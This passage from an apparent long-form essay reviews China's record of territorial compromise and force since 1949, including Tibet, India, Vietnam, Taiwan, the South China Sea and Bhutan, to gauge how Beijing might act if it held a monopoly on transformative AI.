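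Something similar happened in 1962. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed attempt at rapid industrialisation, had led to a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people, and that spring more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union. China then opened negotiations with Pakistan, Mongolia and North Korea, whose requests for talks it had previously turned down. It conceded about 12,000 square kilometres to Mongolia alone.

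From the mid-1960s until the late 1980s, China offered no new compromises. It began compromising again after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, when the party wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam, and continued through the 1990s as separatist violence spread in Xinjiang. In 1996 a leaked Central Committee document told officials to use diplomacy to make neighbouring states restrain separatists. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, closed newspapers and dissolved political parties, and Kyrgyzstan's president promised that nobody would use Kyrgyz soil against China.

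Another explanation is that China compromised to win allies against the Soviet Union. Fravel answers that China approached Burma, Nepal and India while its relations with Moscow were still cordial, and that it negotiated with the Soviet Union itself in 1964. His own theory does not explain the talks with Burma in 1956, the transfer of an island to North Vietnam in 1957, or the division of two river islands with Russia in 2004. But it has an advantage over explanations based on China's general character or strength, because neither changed between 1956, when China refused to talk to Nepal, and 1960, when the two countries reached an agreement.

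Andrew Taffer suggests a less reassuring reading in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, in which China uses periods of both conciliation and escalation to strengthen its claims. This fits the disputes at sea better than the land borders, where China signed treaties, some hundreds of pages long, that make its old claims harder to revive.

### When China fought

Fravel explains the use of force in territorial disputes as a form of preventive war. A state's position in a dispute depends on how much of the contested land it holds and whether its forces can reach the rest. A state in a strong position can wait for a good settlement, but one whose position is weakening may fight now because it expects to do worse later.

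On land, China used force against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours with armies strong enough to challenge its claims, but not against weaker ones. It also fought over places where it held little or no territory, such as Taiwan and the offshore islands. In 1954 American and Taiwanese officials were discussing a defence treaty that Chinese leaders thought would make Taiwan's separation permanent. Mao told the Politburo that they had to find a way to prevent it, and in September the army began shelling Jinmen, an island off the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held. The United States and Taiwan still signed the treaty that December. China shelled Jinmen again in 1958, after learning that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable missiles in Taiwan.

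The count of 16 uses of force leaves out some of China's largest. Tibet and Korea are not among the 23 disputes, and Fravel excludes the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because he thinks China was not fighting for territory. These omissions suit his aim of explaining territorial disputes between states, but a forecast of expansion has to include all three cases.

#### Tibet, 1950–51

Tibet had governed itself since the fall of the Qing dynasty, though no major power recognised it as independent. In October 1950 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) crossed the upper Yangtze and quickly destroyed the small Tibetan army at Chamdo. In May 1951 Tibetan delegates signed an agreement in Beijing that accepted Chinese sovereignty in return for a promise that the Dalai Lama's government could continue. China imposed direct rule after the revolt of 1959.

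China took all of Tibet and kept it. The Tibet Autonomous Region covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, roughly five times the area of Fravel's 23 disputes combined, so the finding that China has seized little land holds only if one starts counting after Tibet. Beijing already regarded Tibet as Chinese, which puts the conquest at level two. It is also the PRC's clearest case of facing a weak opponent on land it considered its own. Tibet had no ally willing to fight, and distance and international disapproval did not stop the PLA.

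#### Korea, 1950–53

China entered the Korean War in October 1950, as American-led forces approached its border after defeating North Korea's invasion of the South. Its leaders wanted to keep a hostile army away from Manchuria and to save a communist ally. After China's first victories, Mao also hoped to drive the Americans out of Korea. Chinese troops took Seoul in January 1951, lost it in March and then fought to a stalemate near the original dividing line. China's official count of its dead is almost 200,000.

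China annexed no territory in the Korean War. Its last troops left North Korea in 1958, and in a 1962 border settlement it gave North Korea most of the disputed area around Mount Paektu. Although North Korea owed its survival to China and had Chinese troops on its soil for several years, it did not become even a reliable satellite. The Soviet Union was a rival patron, which gave Kim Il Sung more independence from China. China also lost its chance to take Taiwan when the war led President Truman to send the US Seventh Fleet into the strait in June 1950 and China postponed its planned assault.

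#### India, 1962

China and India disputed about 125,000 square kilometres in the Himalayas. In April 1960 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a swap. China would accept India's position in the east if India accepted China's control of Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west through which China had built a road. The swap would have left China with about 26% of the disputed land, but Nehru refused it.

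Both sides then raced to occupy empty ground. By late 1961 Indian intelligence reported that China had as many as 21 new posts in the west, controlling another 4,600 square kilometres. Nehru responded with the "forward policy", and in the spring and summer of 1962 India set up 36 posts there, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied 3,000 square kilometres. Chinese leaders saw India's posts, the unrest in Xinjiang and Taiwan's preparations to invade the mainland as attempts to exploit the famine. They decided on war in October, after India had refused for the third time to negotiate without preconditions. A Chinese diplomat later recalled that Mao expected the attack to bring ten years of stability on the border.

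The PLA attacked India on 20 October 1962 and again in November. It broke the Indian defences and overran much of the eastern sector, coming close to the plains of Assam. China then declared a ceasefire and withdrew from the land it had captured in the east, all of which it claimed, but kept Aksai Chin. Fravel estimates that China may have gained about 1,000 square kilometres from the war.

China therefore ended the war close to the terms Zhou had offered two years earlier. That is strong evidence that its main aim was to secure the road and stop the Indian advance, because it had just won most of the land it claimed and then withdrew from the eastern sector. But holding that sector would have been difficult, since winter was about to close the passes behind the Chinese troops and the United States had begun flying weapons to India. The withdrawal shows that Chinese leaders did not want the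 land enough to accept that difficulty and risk, but they might have kept it if there had been almost none.

The peace between China and India was imperfect. A clash at the Nathu La pass in 1967 killed 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers, and in 1986 China occupied an observation post that Indian troops had left for the winter.

#### The Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and begun to patrol aggressively. In 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia, a communist ally, which made Chinese leaders fear that they might be next. China meant the ambush as a warning to a much stronger opponent, and it risked a nuclear war. Soviet patrols did become less aggressive, but the build-up continued through the 1970s. China gained no significant territory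 at the time and received the island under the 1991 treaty.

The case counts against any theory that China fights only when it can win easily. Its leaders were most willing to take risks when they felt threatened.

#### The Paracels, 1974

The Paracel Islands lie south-east of Hainan, China's southernmost province. From the 1950s China held one group of the islands and South Vietnam held the other. When South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from several islands in 1959, China did not have the navy to respond. In the early 1970s oil companies became interested in the South China Sea, and South Vietnam and the Philippines began occupying islands that China also claimed. In January 1974 Chinese and South Vietnamese ships clashed, and China took the rest of the Paracels, which it has held ever since.

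Fravel attributes China's 1974 attack in the Paracels to its weakening position in the region's waters. But China also had an opportunity, because American troops had left South Vietnam the year before and South Vietnam's government was losing a civil war. Fravel rejects opportunity as a general explanation because China did not exploit moments of Soviet or American distraction, though he concedes that better ships made the seizure possible. The two explanations are hard to separate in the Paracels, since China's position in the wider dispute was weakening just as South Vietnam lost American protection.

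#### Vietnam, 1979

In February 1979 more than 200,000 Chinese troops invaded northern Vietnam. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union the previous November, then invaded Cambodia and overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's ally. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, wanted to punish Vietnam and show that Moscow could not protect it.

The PLA captured several provincial capitals, including Lang Son, on the road to Hanoi. On 5 March China announced that it had achieved its goals, and by the middle of the month its troops had withdrawn, destroying bridges, factories and railways as they left. They had fought badly and suffered heavy losses, and Vietnamese forces stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. China kept at most a few patches of disputed ground along the border. It attacked Vietnamese hilltops repeatedly until 1984, and Fravel admits that his theory of decline does not explain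 those assaults. In 1999 the two countries evenly divided the 227 square kilometres in dispute.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence of restraint than the one in 1962. China had never claimed Lang Son, and staying would have meant a guerrilla war against one of the world's most experienced armies, which had Soviet backing. The war does show that China will invade a neighbour over its foreign policy, even with no land at stake. China did so with a mediocre army and a hostile superpower to its north. With a monopoly on transformative AI, it could do so far more easily, and the aim would be to make the neighbour obey, which is level three.

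#### Johnson Reef, 1988

By the 1980s Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines were occupying more and more of the Spratly Islands, in the southern half of the South China Sea, while China held none. In January 1988 its navy landed on Fiery Cross Reef. In March it fought Vietnamese forces for Johnson Reef and won, killing 64 Vietnamese. China took six reefs in about three months and has kept them all.

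China handed back most of the land it captured from India and Vietnam, but it has kept every island and reef it took by force. The reefs had no inhabitants to govern and needed few resources to hold, and the countries that lost them could offer nothing in return that China valued as much as it had valued Nepal's help against Tibetan rebels.

### Only its neighbours

Panickssery's claim that China has fought only countries on its borders is nearly true of the PRC. In Korea its main opponent was the United States, joined by troops from more than a dozen other distant countries, and in the late 1960s Chinese anti-aircraft units fired on American planes over North Vietnam. But both wars took place in countries bordering China, and China has never sent an army to fight on another continent.

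One reply is that China could not have done so. The record at sea supports this. China did nothing about the Paracels in 1959, when its navy was too weak, and took them in 1974. It could not hold reefs in the more distant Spratlys in the 1970s and seized six there in 1988. Each time, China used force soon after it became able to. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study from the US National Defense University, adds that China's awareness of American superiority helps explain why no crisis after the Korean War became a direct war with the United States.

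Weakness explains why China did not fight in Africa or Latin America, but not why it signed treaties with neighbours it could easily have invaded: Mongolia, Burma, Nepal, Laos and Kazakhstan. Some of them had protectors, Mongolia in particular, but Burma had none, and China still accepted 18% of the land it disputed there.

China looks less peaceful in statistical comparisons than in the list of treaties. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston counted militarised disputes from 1949 to 1992, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He found that China entered more of them than any other major power except the United States, and tended to use a high level of force in them, especially over territory. Part of the reason is geography, since China has had more territorial disputes than any other state since the Second World War.

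*Correlates of War and Sino Revisionism*, a doctoral dissertation, examined 461 pairings of states in disputes over a fifty-year period. Rivalries, alliances, arms races and territorial demands predicted violence short of war, but not when wars would begin. The dissertation describes China as averse to war between states but prone to violence. *The Taming of The Red Dragon*, which covers 1949 to 2001, attributes the violence to Mao's generation, who saw China as a revolutionary challenger to the international system. On this account, China became less violent as it joined that system after Mao's death. That would be reassuring if the change in outlook is permanent, but if it depends on China's need for foreign markets and technology, a monopoly on transformative AI could undo it.

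### If AI made the party safe at home

In Fravel's theory, China gave up land when it needed its neighbours' help against unrest. The theory implies, though Fravel does not argue this himself, that the party would lose its main reason to concede if AI could find separatists before they organised. It would no longer need Kazakhstan to arrest them or Nepal to let Chinese troops across the border. Fravel made a similar point in 2005, when he wrote that the state's growing strength in the borderlands left it with less reason to compromise with India and Bhutan.

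This counts against the hope that a party secure at home would be gentler abroad. The party was more generous to other states over land borders when it felt insecure, though insecurity may also make it harsher towards its own citizens.

The loss would matter most in disputes that are still open, since China already has border treaties with its other land neighbours. Fravel expected those treaties to last, partly because they are so precise and partly because China needed good relations with the rest of Asia. A monopoly on transformative AI might remove that need, though the treaties would be just as precise.

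The party might also lose a reason to fight. It used force when its position was slipping, and trouble at home made foreign moves look more threatening, as in 1962. A secure party with an overwhelming lead would have less cause for alarm and could wait. But it could gain just as much with fewer wars. When talks over Hong Kong began in 1982, Britain asked to keep governing the colony after 1997. China could have taken it at any time, and conceded nothing on sovereignty. Within 18 months Britain was negotiating the terms of the handover, and China got the whole territory without fighting.

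The party might also start a preventive war if it thought a foreign laboratory was about to end its monopoly on transformative AI, since it has fought over much smaller stakes when its position was declining. Fravel's cases concern land, so applying them to technology is speculative, but they suggest that the party would be more dangerous while it feared losing its lead than once it felt secure.

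## Taiwan, the South China Sea and the Indian border

China still disputes territory with Taiwan, Japan, India, Bhutan and several states around the South China Sea. A stronger China would most probably act first in these places, and its conduct there is a test of whether its ambitions grow with its power. China may be claiming more as it becomes able to take more, or it may be enforcing the same claims harder. Pekingnology treats which of these is true as the central question about Beijing's intentions.

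China's military power has grown. According to Carr and Köhler's *China* (2025), a chapter of that year's Munich Security Report, China had 53 large surface warships in 1999 and 102 in 2024. Its launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threaten American bases in the western Pacific, increased from 46 to 352 over the same period. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports a consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024 and the United States $152 billion. Other researchers dispute the consultancy's method, and total American military spending in 2025 was almost three times China's.

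### Taiwan

The Qing dynasty ruled Taiwan from 1684 until 1895, when it ceded the island to Japan. The Republic of China took it over in 1945, and its government fled there in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists. The party did not always want the island. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help both Korea and Taiwan win independence from Japan. By 1949 they were demanding Taiwan, and have done so ever since.

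The National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) describes Taiwan as a question left over from the civil war and allows "non-peaceful means" in three circumstances:

- "Taiwan independence" forces cause the island's secession from China in fact.
- Major incidents occur that would lead to secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

The first two conditions for using force depend mostly on what Taiwan does. The third depends on Beijing's own judgement, so the party could invoke it without any new move by Taiwan. China's cabinet and its Central Military Commission decide whether to use force and tell the legislature afterwards. The law does not commit Beijing to a war, because the Chinese verb translated as "shall" means something closer to "may".

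China now offers Taiwan worse terms for unification than it once did, though it has not widened its claim to the island. White papers in 1993 and 2000 promised that Beijing would send no troops or administrators to Taiwan after unification. The 2022 white paper left that promise out. In June 2024, the government cited the 2005 Anti-Secession Law when it issued 22 articles on punishing advocates of independence as criminals, according to CSIS's *Employing "Non-Peaceful" Means Against Taiwan*.

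China's military pressure on Taiwan has grown far more than its claim to the island. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in response. For decades afterwards, aircraft from both sides mostly kept to their own half of the strait, until China began to ignore the median line in 2020. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, China fired missiles over the island.

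Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft, but writers often combine two different series. The narrower one counts aircraft that cross the median line or enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area outside its territorial airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. The wider one counts every Chinese military aircraft detected nearby. A ruling-party report described by the Taipei Times (2026) shows a jump from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023, apparently because it switches from the narrower count to the wider one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* uses the narrower count for both years, and that count fell slightly in 2023. Militarnyi's *China Achieved Record Military Presence in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* gives a comparable figure for 2025, and the Taiwan Security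 Monitor (2026), a project at George Mason University, gives the wider count for 2026.

| Year | Aircraft across the median line or in the zone | All military aircraft detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | – |
| 2021 | 953 | – |
| 2022 | 1,732 | – |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | about 5,700 |
| 2026, to October | – | 2,264 |

Chinese military flights near Taiwan in the first ten months of 2026 totalled about half the 4,569 in the same months of 2025. CNA's *中共擾台軍機減半* (2026) relays several explanations: better relations between Washington and Beijing, unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, an anti-corruption purge in the armed forces, and a change of method. The last has good support, because activity at sea rose as flights fell. Taiwan's coast guard counted 30 Chinese vessels around the island in May 2026, 55 in June and 244 in a later month,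 excluding warships, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan detects 2 PLA aircraft, 5 PLAN vessels operating near territory* (2026). Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (2026) records that on 31 October the Chinese coast guard announced a "regular law-enforcement patrol" east of Taiwan. Enforcing Chinese law in those waters treats them as if they already belonged to China, with less risk of war than a bomber patrol. The flights have also continued, and in early November Taiwan counted 49 aircraft in a single day, the most of the year, according to Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026).

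In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. They added that Chinese officials think an amphibious assault would carry "a high risk of failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two assessments are compatible, because China can want the ability to win a war by 2027 without planning to start one then.

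The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported in October that American officials still thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They said the purge had delayed military preparations and Beijing hoped Taiwan's 2028 presidential election would produce a friendlier government. They think China may consider force if the ruling party wins again. In November a bipartisan commission that advises Congress said the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years. It expects Beijing to turn to shipping controls or a blockade if political methods fail, according to Jiji Press's *中国、対日圧力を多角化* (2026).

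This evidence suggests that the difficulty of an invasion is much of what restrains China. Beijing probably does prefer gradual pressure to war, as Scobell and He argue in *Half right, all wrong*. But it would also prefer gradual pressure if it were willing to accept almost any losses to take Taiwan and expected to be defeated in a battle for it.

### What the chip industry changes

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that American laboratories use to train AI. China's best manufacturer is years behind, mainly because the United States and its allies stop it from buying the best equipment. Controlling TSMC's factories would therefore be very valuable to Beijing.

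However, production could soon stop even if an invader captured the factories undamaged. They need machines, spare parts, software and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and engineers who might flee or refuse to work.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, a tenth of its output, and would cost China about a sixth of its output. American intelligence agencies expect a war to disrupt technology supply chains even if the United States stays out, according to Particle News' *US intelligence Beijing has no 2027 Taiwan invasion plan*. Dependence on Taiwanese chips gives more countries a reason to oppose an attack.

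This deterrent weakens if Beijing cares mainly about its relative position. American export controls already limit its access to TSMC's best chips, so losing the factories would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. If the party were behind and feared an American monopoly, it might see an advantage in a war that destroyed the factories. If it already had a monopoly itself, it would presumably have enough chips of its own and need TSMC less, but it might still want to keep the factories from supplying anyone who tried to catch up.

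### The South China Sea

China claims all the islands and reefs in the Paracels and the Spratlys, as well as Scarborough Shoal, saying that Chinese sailors discovered and used them centuries ago. Vietnam also claims the Paracels and Spratlys, the Philippines claims Scarborough and many of the Spratlys, and Malaysia and Brunei have smaller claims. In 1947 the Republic of China published a map with eleven dashes around most of the sea. The PRC kept the map and later removed two dashes near Vietnam. In 2009 it attached a nine-dash version to a note to the United Nations. It has never fully explained whether it claims only the islands inside the dashes or also the water, fish and gas between them.

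In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the disputed Scarborough Shoal, about 220 kilometres west of the main Philippine island of Luzon, and Chinese government ships blocked it. In June American diplomats believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled access ever since. This supports Doshi's charge that Beijing takes advantage of concessions, though Beijing denies that it had agreed to withdraw.

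In late 2013 China began dredging sand onto seven reefs it held in the Spratlys, including the six it had taken in 1988. Within about two years it had made some 13 square kilometres of land and started to build three military-grade runways. Xi said in Washington in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but by 2018 it had put missiles on them. Other claimants have also built on their reefs, as Kang and his co-authors point out, and Vietnam has done so on a large scale since 2021. China built faster than the other claimants, and its bases were larger.

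The Philippines took the dispute to an international tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified. In July 2016 the judges ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line beyond what the convention allows. They also ruled that no feature in the Spratlys entitles its owner to a 200-nautical-mile exclusive economic zone. They did not rule on who owns the islands. China refused to take part and called the ruling null and void. But a few months later, after a new Philippine president chose not to press the ruling and sought better relations, China let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal.

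China has since enforced its position more roughly. In June 2024 its coast guard rammed a Philippine boat and injured several sailors, according to Carr and Köhler. The Philippines was resupplying a small garrison on a ship it had deliberately run aground at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999. In July the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supply trips. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided near Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine vessel, and in September China declared a nature reserve there. Antena 3 reports that in October 2026 Taiwan's national security chief, Joseph Wu, published a map showing more than 30 Chinese warships and almost 20 other government ships in the East and South China Seas and the waters east of Taiwan and the Philippines.

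Even so, China has not evicted a garrison from any reef since 1988. Scarborough Shoal was unoccupied when China took control of it. The Philippines has nine outposts in the Spratlys that China could overrun in a day, and the most likely reason it hasn't is the Philippines' defence treaty with the United States. Vietnam holds more outposts than anyone but has no such ally, so China must have other reasons for leaving those alone. It may do so because Vietnam would fight and because it values Vietnam's trade and neutrality.

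### The Senkaku Islands

Japan annexed the Senkakus, a few uninhabited islets north-east of Taiwan, in 1895. China, which calls them the Diaoyu Islands, says that they belonged to Taiwan and that Japan should have returned them in 1945. But a People's Daily article in 1953 listed them among the Ryukyus, the Japanese island chain that includes Okinawa. Beijing made its claim official only in December 1971, after a UN-sponsored survey suggested that there might be oil nearby.

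The PRC added this claim when it was poor and weak, so the case fits neither hypothesis well. The list of claims can evidently grow, but the PRC added this one because of the prospect of oil.

China's conduct did change as its power grew. Its government ships rarely visited the islands until 2008. After Japan's government bought three of them from a private owner in 2012, China began patrols that now take place almost every day. It has not tried to land troops, and the United States says its defence treaty with Japan covers the islands. Relations worsened again in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, spoke about Japan's possible involvement in a war over Taiwan. China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan, and Chinese fishing boats gathered in formation in the East China Sea. According to Jiji Press, the congressional commission thinks China's coast guard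 patrols east of Taiwan in July 2026 were also meant to challenge Japan's jurisdiction there.

Some Chinese commentators go further. In 2013 the People's Daily published an article by two scholars who called the status of the Ryukyus unresolved, and state media returned to the subject in late 2025. The government has not claimed the islands, which have well over a million Japanese inhabitants. Doing so would be a clear example of level five.

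### The border with India

China holds Aksai Chin, about 38,000 square kilometres that India claims. It also claims about 90,000 square kilometres further east, which India governs as the state of Arunachal Pradesh. Beijing says British officials drew the eastern border with Tibetan representatives who had no right to sign for China. Both claims date from the PRC's first decade.

China now demands more for a border settlement with India than it once did. In 1960 Zhou Enlai offered a deal that would have left each country with the land it held, and Deng Xiaoping revived the idea around 1980. In 1985 Chinese negotiators began to ask for land in the east as well, and they later focused on Tawang, a town with an important Tibetan monastery. China had long claimed this land but had been willing to give it up. China's power had grown little relative to India's by 1985, so power alone does not explain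 the change well. Worry about Tibet may explain it better.

In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops moved into several areas that both armies had patrolled in Ladakh, on the western part of the border. India had been building roads nearby and had changed Ladakh's legal status the year before. On 15 June soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, because the two countries had agreed not to use guns there. Twenty Indians died, and eight months later China acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first combat deaths on the border since 1975. China then asserted sovereignty over the whole valley, which India said exaggerated China's earlier claim.

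The two armies pulled back from Galwan within weeks, and from three other places by September 2022. Some of these pullbacks created buffer zones that neither side may enter, and Indian critics say India used to patrol much of this land. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrols at the last two standoff sites, Depsang and Demchok. Relations then improved. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, visited China in August 2025, and direct flights resumed that autumn. But tens of thousands of extra troops stayed near the frontier, and the two governments have not settled the border.

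China used its greater strength to shift the position on the ground along the Indian border by a few kilometres. It compromised after India matched its deployment and banned many Chinese apps and investments. India's economy is much weaker than China's, but India has nuclear weapons and can inflict heavy losses on any advance in the mountains.

### Bhutan

Bhutan has fewer than a million people and a tiny army, and relies on India for much of its security. In the 1990s China offered to drop its claim to 495 square kilometres in northern Bhutan if Bhutan gave up 269 in the west, but Bhutan did not accept. The western land includes Doklam, a plateau that overlooks the narrow corridor connecting north-eastern India to the rest of India. In 2017 Chinese soldiers began to extend a road at Doklam, Indian troops crossed the border to stop them, and the two forces faced each other for more than two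 months.

China has also built about 20 villages since 2016 in areas that Bhutan regards as its own, and has moved people into them. In June 2020, its representative at an international environmental fund objected to a grant for the Sakteng wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan and called the area disputed. Sakteng had not come up in 24 rounds of border talks, but Beijing said the eastern sector had always been in dispute. In 2021 the two governments agreed on a three-step plan for a settlement, but they have not signed a treaty.

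China's conduct towards Bhutan is the best recent evidence that its claims grow, and Bhutan could not resist alone. China was much less generous to Bhutan than it had been to Tajikistan, probably because it is using the villages and the claim to Sakteng as leverage to gain Doklam, which matters to China because of India. If so, they strengthen an old demand, but some Bhutanese have still lost their pastures.

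### Wider claims or harder enforcement

| Dispute | Date of the PRC's claim | Change in what China demands | Change in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | by 1949 | same territory, worse terms | air and naval pressure, then coast guard patrols |
| South China Sea | by 1951 | same islands, broader claims to the waters | Scarborough in 2012, bases from 2013, rammings |
| Senkakus | 1971 | none since | near-daily patrols since 2012 |
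| India | 1950s | land in the east since 1985 | advances in Ladakh in 2020, partly reversed |
| Bhutan | 1950s | Sakteng since 2020 | villages since 2016 |

The enforcement hypothesis fits better. As China grew stronger, it became tougher in all five disputes, mostly after 2008. Its formal claims to land barely changed, and the one clear addition since 1971 is a nature reserve of less than 1,000 square kilometres. In *The Defensive Aggressor*, Chan (2026), one of Kang's co-authors, similarly concludes that China's goals have stayed the same since 1949 while its tools for pursuing them have expanded.

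The two hypotheses differ less than they seem to, because several of the old claims are vague. A government can leave a dashed line where it is and assert more rights inside it each decade. It can also read the third condition of the Anti-Secession Law more loosely when an invasion becomes easier. For fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a broader reading of an old map had the same effect as a new claim. Aaron Friedberg, a former American official, writes of China's "expanding territorial claims", and the evidence for that description is stronger at sea than on land.

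All of this happened while China faced rivals it could not ignore. The United States is bound by treaty to defend Japan and the Philippines and might defend Taiwan, and India has nuclear weapons. The record therefore supports a forecast of level two better than a forecast of any higher level. If no rival could stop it, the party would very probably enforce its existing claims, beginning with Taiwan.

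### After Taiwan

Elbridge Colby, Hal Brands and Michael Beckley all expect China to have further targets after Taiwan. In a 2022 book quoted by Pekingnology, Brands and Beckley say they think Beijing would like to humble Vietnam, but they call the Philippines "an even juicier target". Kang and his co-authors find no evidence that China threatens the existence of any country it does not already claim.

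Colby argues that Taiwan matters because it sits in the middle of the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines and beyond that restricts the Chinese navy's access to the open Pacific. From bases on Taiwan, China could reach the open ocean and threaten its neighbours one at a time, and each would doubt American protection more than the last. Brands and Beckley think that China's economy is slowing and its enemies are uniting, and that powers in this position often attack before their chances get worse. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) identifies the island chain as the current focus of China's armed forces. None of this depends on China having a secret plan to conquer the Philippines, and nobody has produced evidence of such a plan.

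Kang and his co-authors base their argument on what China has claimed and for how long. China has never claimed Luzon or Hanoi, even though Chinese dynasties ruled northern Vietnam for about a thousand years, and it has kept to its 1999 land border treaty with Vietnam. They also say that the rest of the region agrees that Taiwan is Chinese, so seizing it would not show that China wants to take foreign countries. This overstates the agreement, since Japan, for example, says only that it "understands and respects" Beijing's position.

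Much of the dispute disappears once territory China claims is separated from countries it has never claimed. After taking Taiwan, China would probably take more islands. Taiwan holds Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratlys, so China would gain that too, and the nearby Philippine outposts would be easier to seize if the United States had just failed to defend Taiwan. China took the Paracels in 1974 and reefs in the Spratlys in 1988, but it already claimed all of them. Since 1949 it has not conquered a country it didn't already claim, and it has not stated any aim to do so.

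The more serious possibility is level three, between the two. Taiwan is about 110 kilometres from the nearest inhabited Japanese island and about 350 from Luzon. A Chinese garrison there would face American bases in Japan and the Philippines, and Beijing might decide it would not be safe until those bases closed. Something similar happened after China took Tibet, which gave it a border with India and a road to defend.

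## How Beijing uses power beyond its borders

China already has considerable influence over countries whose land it does not claim. It has military facilities abroad, lends more than any other government, restricts trade with countries that offend it, and pursues its critics in exile. The demands it makes when it uses this influence are some of the best evidence on levels three and four. A party that cared mainly about its own rule would ask foreigners to respect its claims and stop criticising it, while one that wanted to remake the world would also ask them to adopt its political system.

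### Bases and alliances

China now arguably has two overseas bases, one more than Panickssery counted. The first opened in Djibouti, in the Horn of Africa, in 2017. The second is at Ream, a Cambodian naval base on the Gulf of Thailand. In *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, Erickson (2025) summarizes the Pentagon's findings and lists Ream as operational. Cambodia, whose constitution forbids foreign bases, denies that Ream is one.

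The Pentagon expects China to seek more bases. It says China wants a network of sites from which to supply its forces far from home, according to a passage in The Week's *China wants PLA bases in Pakistan and Bangladesh* (2026). It thinks China has probably considered Angola, Cuba, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, among others. Some sites might have a garrison, while others might only give Chinese ships occasional use of a commercial port. Newsweek reports that American intelligence agencies published a similar list in 2024, which included Sri Lanka, Tanzania and the United Arab Emirates. China may never seek a base in a country it has only "probably considered", and its main rival drew up both lists. Still, the lists are some evidence that China has few bases partly because it started late.

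China has fewer allies than its trade would suggest. Its one defence treaty, with North Korea, dates from 1961, and Carr and Köhler conclude that it "lacks reliable allies". But friendly governments do give it diplomatic help. In 2012 Cambodia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and refused to let a joint statement mention the disputes in the South China Sea, so the foreign ministers' meeting ended without a statement for the first time in 45 years.

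### Loans and construction

Xi launched the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013 to finance ports, railways, power stations and other infrastructure, and about 150 countries have joined. The initiative is a smaller part of China's lending than its fame suggests. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced $2.2 trillion in loans and grants from Chinese state institutions between 2000 and 2023. Infrastructure loans to Belt and Road countries came to $249 billion from 2014 to 2023, a fifth of China's overseas lending in that decade. Poorer countries' share of the lending fell from 88% in 2000 to 24% in 2023. The United States is the largest borrower, with more than $200 billion, and many of those loans were made simply for profit.

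Aid fell from 22% of this money in 2000 to 1% in 2023. Parks and colleagues think Beijing wants to be the lender "that no one can afford to alienate or antagonize". It also uses loans to acquire technology. Since 2015, the share of its lending for foreign takeovers that went to sensitive sectors, such as robotics and quantum computing, has risen from 46% to 88%.

Chan gives a more defensive explanation for the Belt and Road. China imports more oil and coal than any other country. New land and sea routes make it less dependent on the Strait of Malacca and the Suez Canal, which countries aligned with the United States could close. Both explanations can be true, since a railway that protects China's supplies can also leave the country it crosses in debt to Beijing.

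Chinese state lenders include some political conditions in their loan contracts with foreign governments. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 of these contracts and found that those from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with Beijing as a default. A borrower that recognised Taiwan could therefore have to repay its loan immediately. Ten governments moved their recognition from Taipei to Beijing between 2016 and 2024, several after promises of Chinese investment. China lends to both democracies and dictatorships, and does not make loans conditional on one-party rule.

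### Trade as punishment

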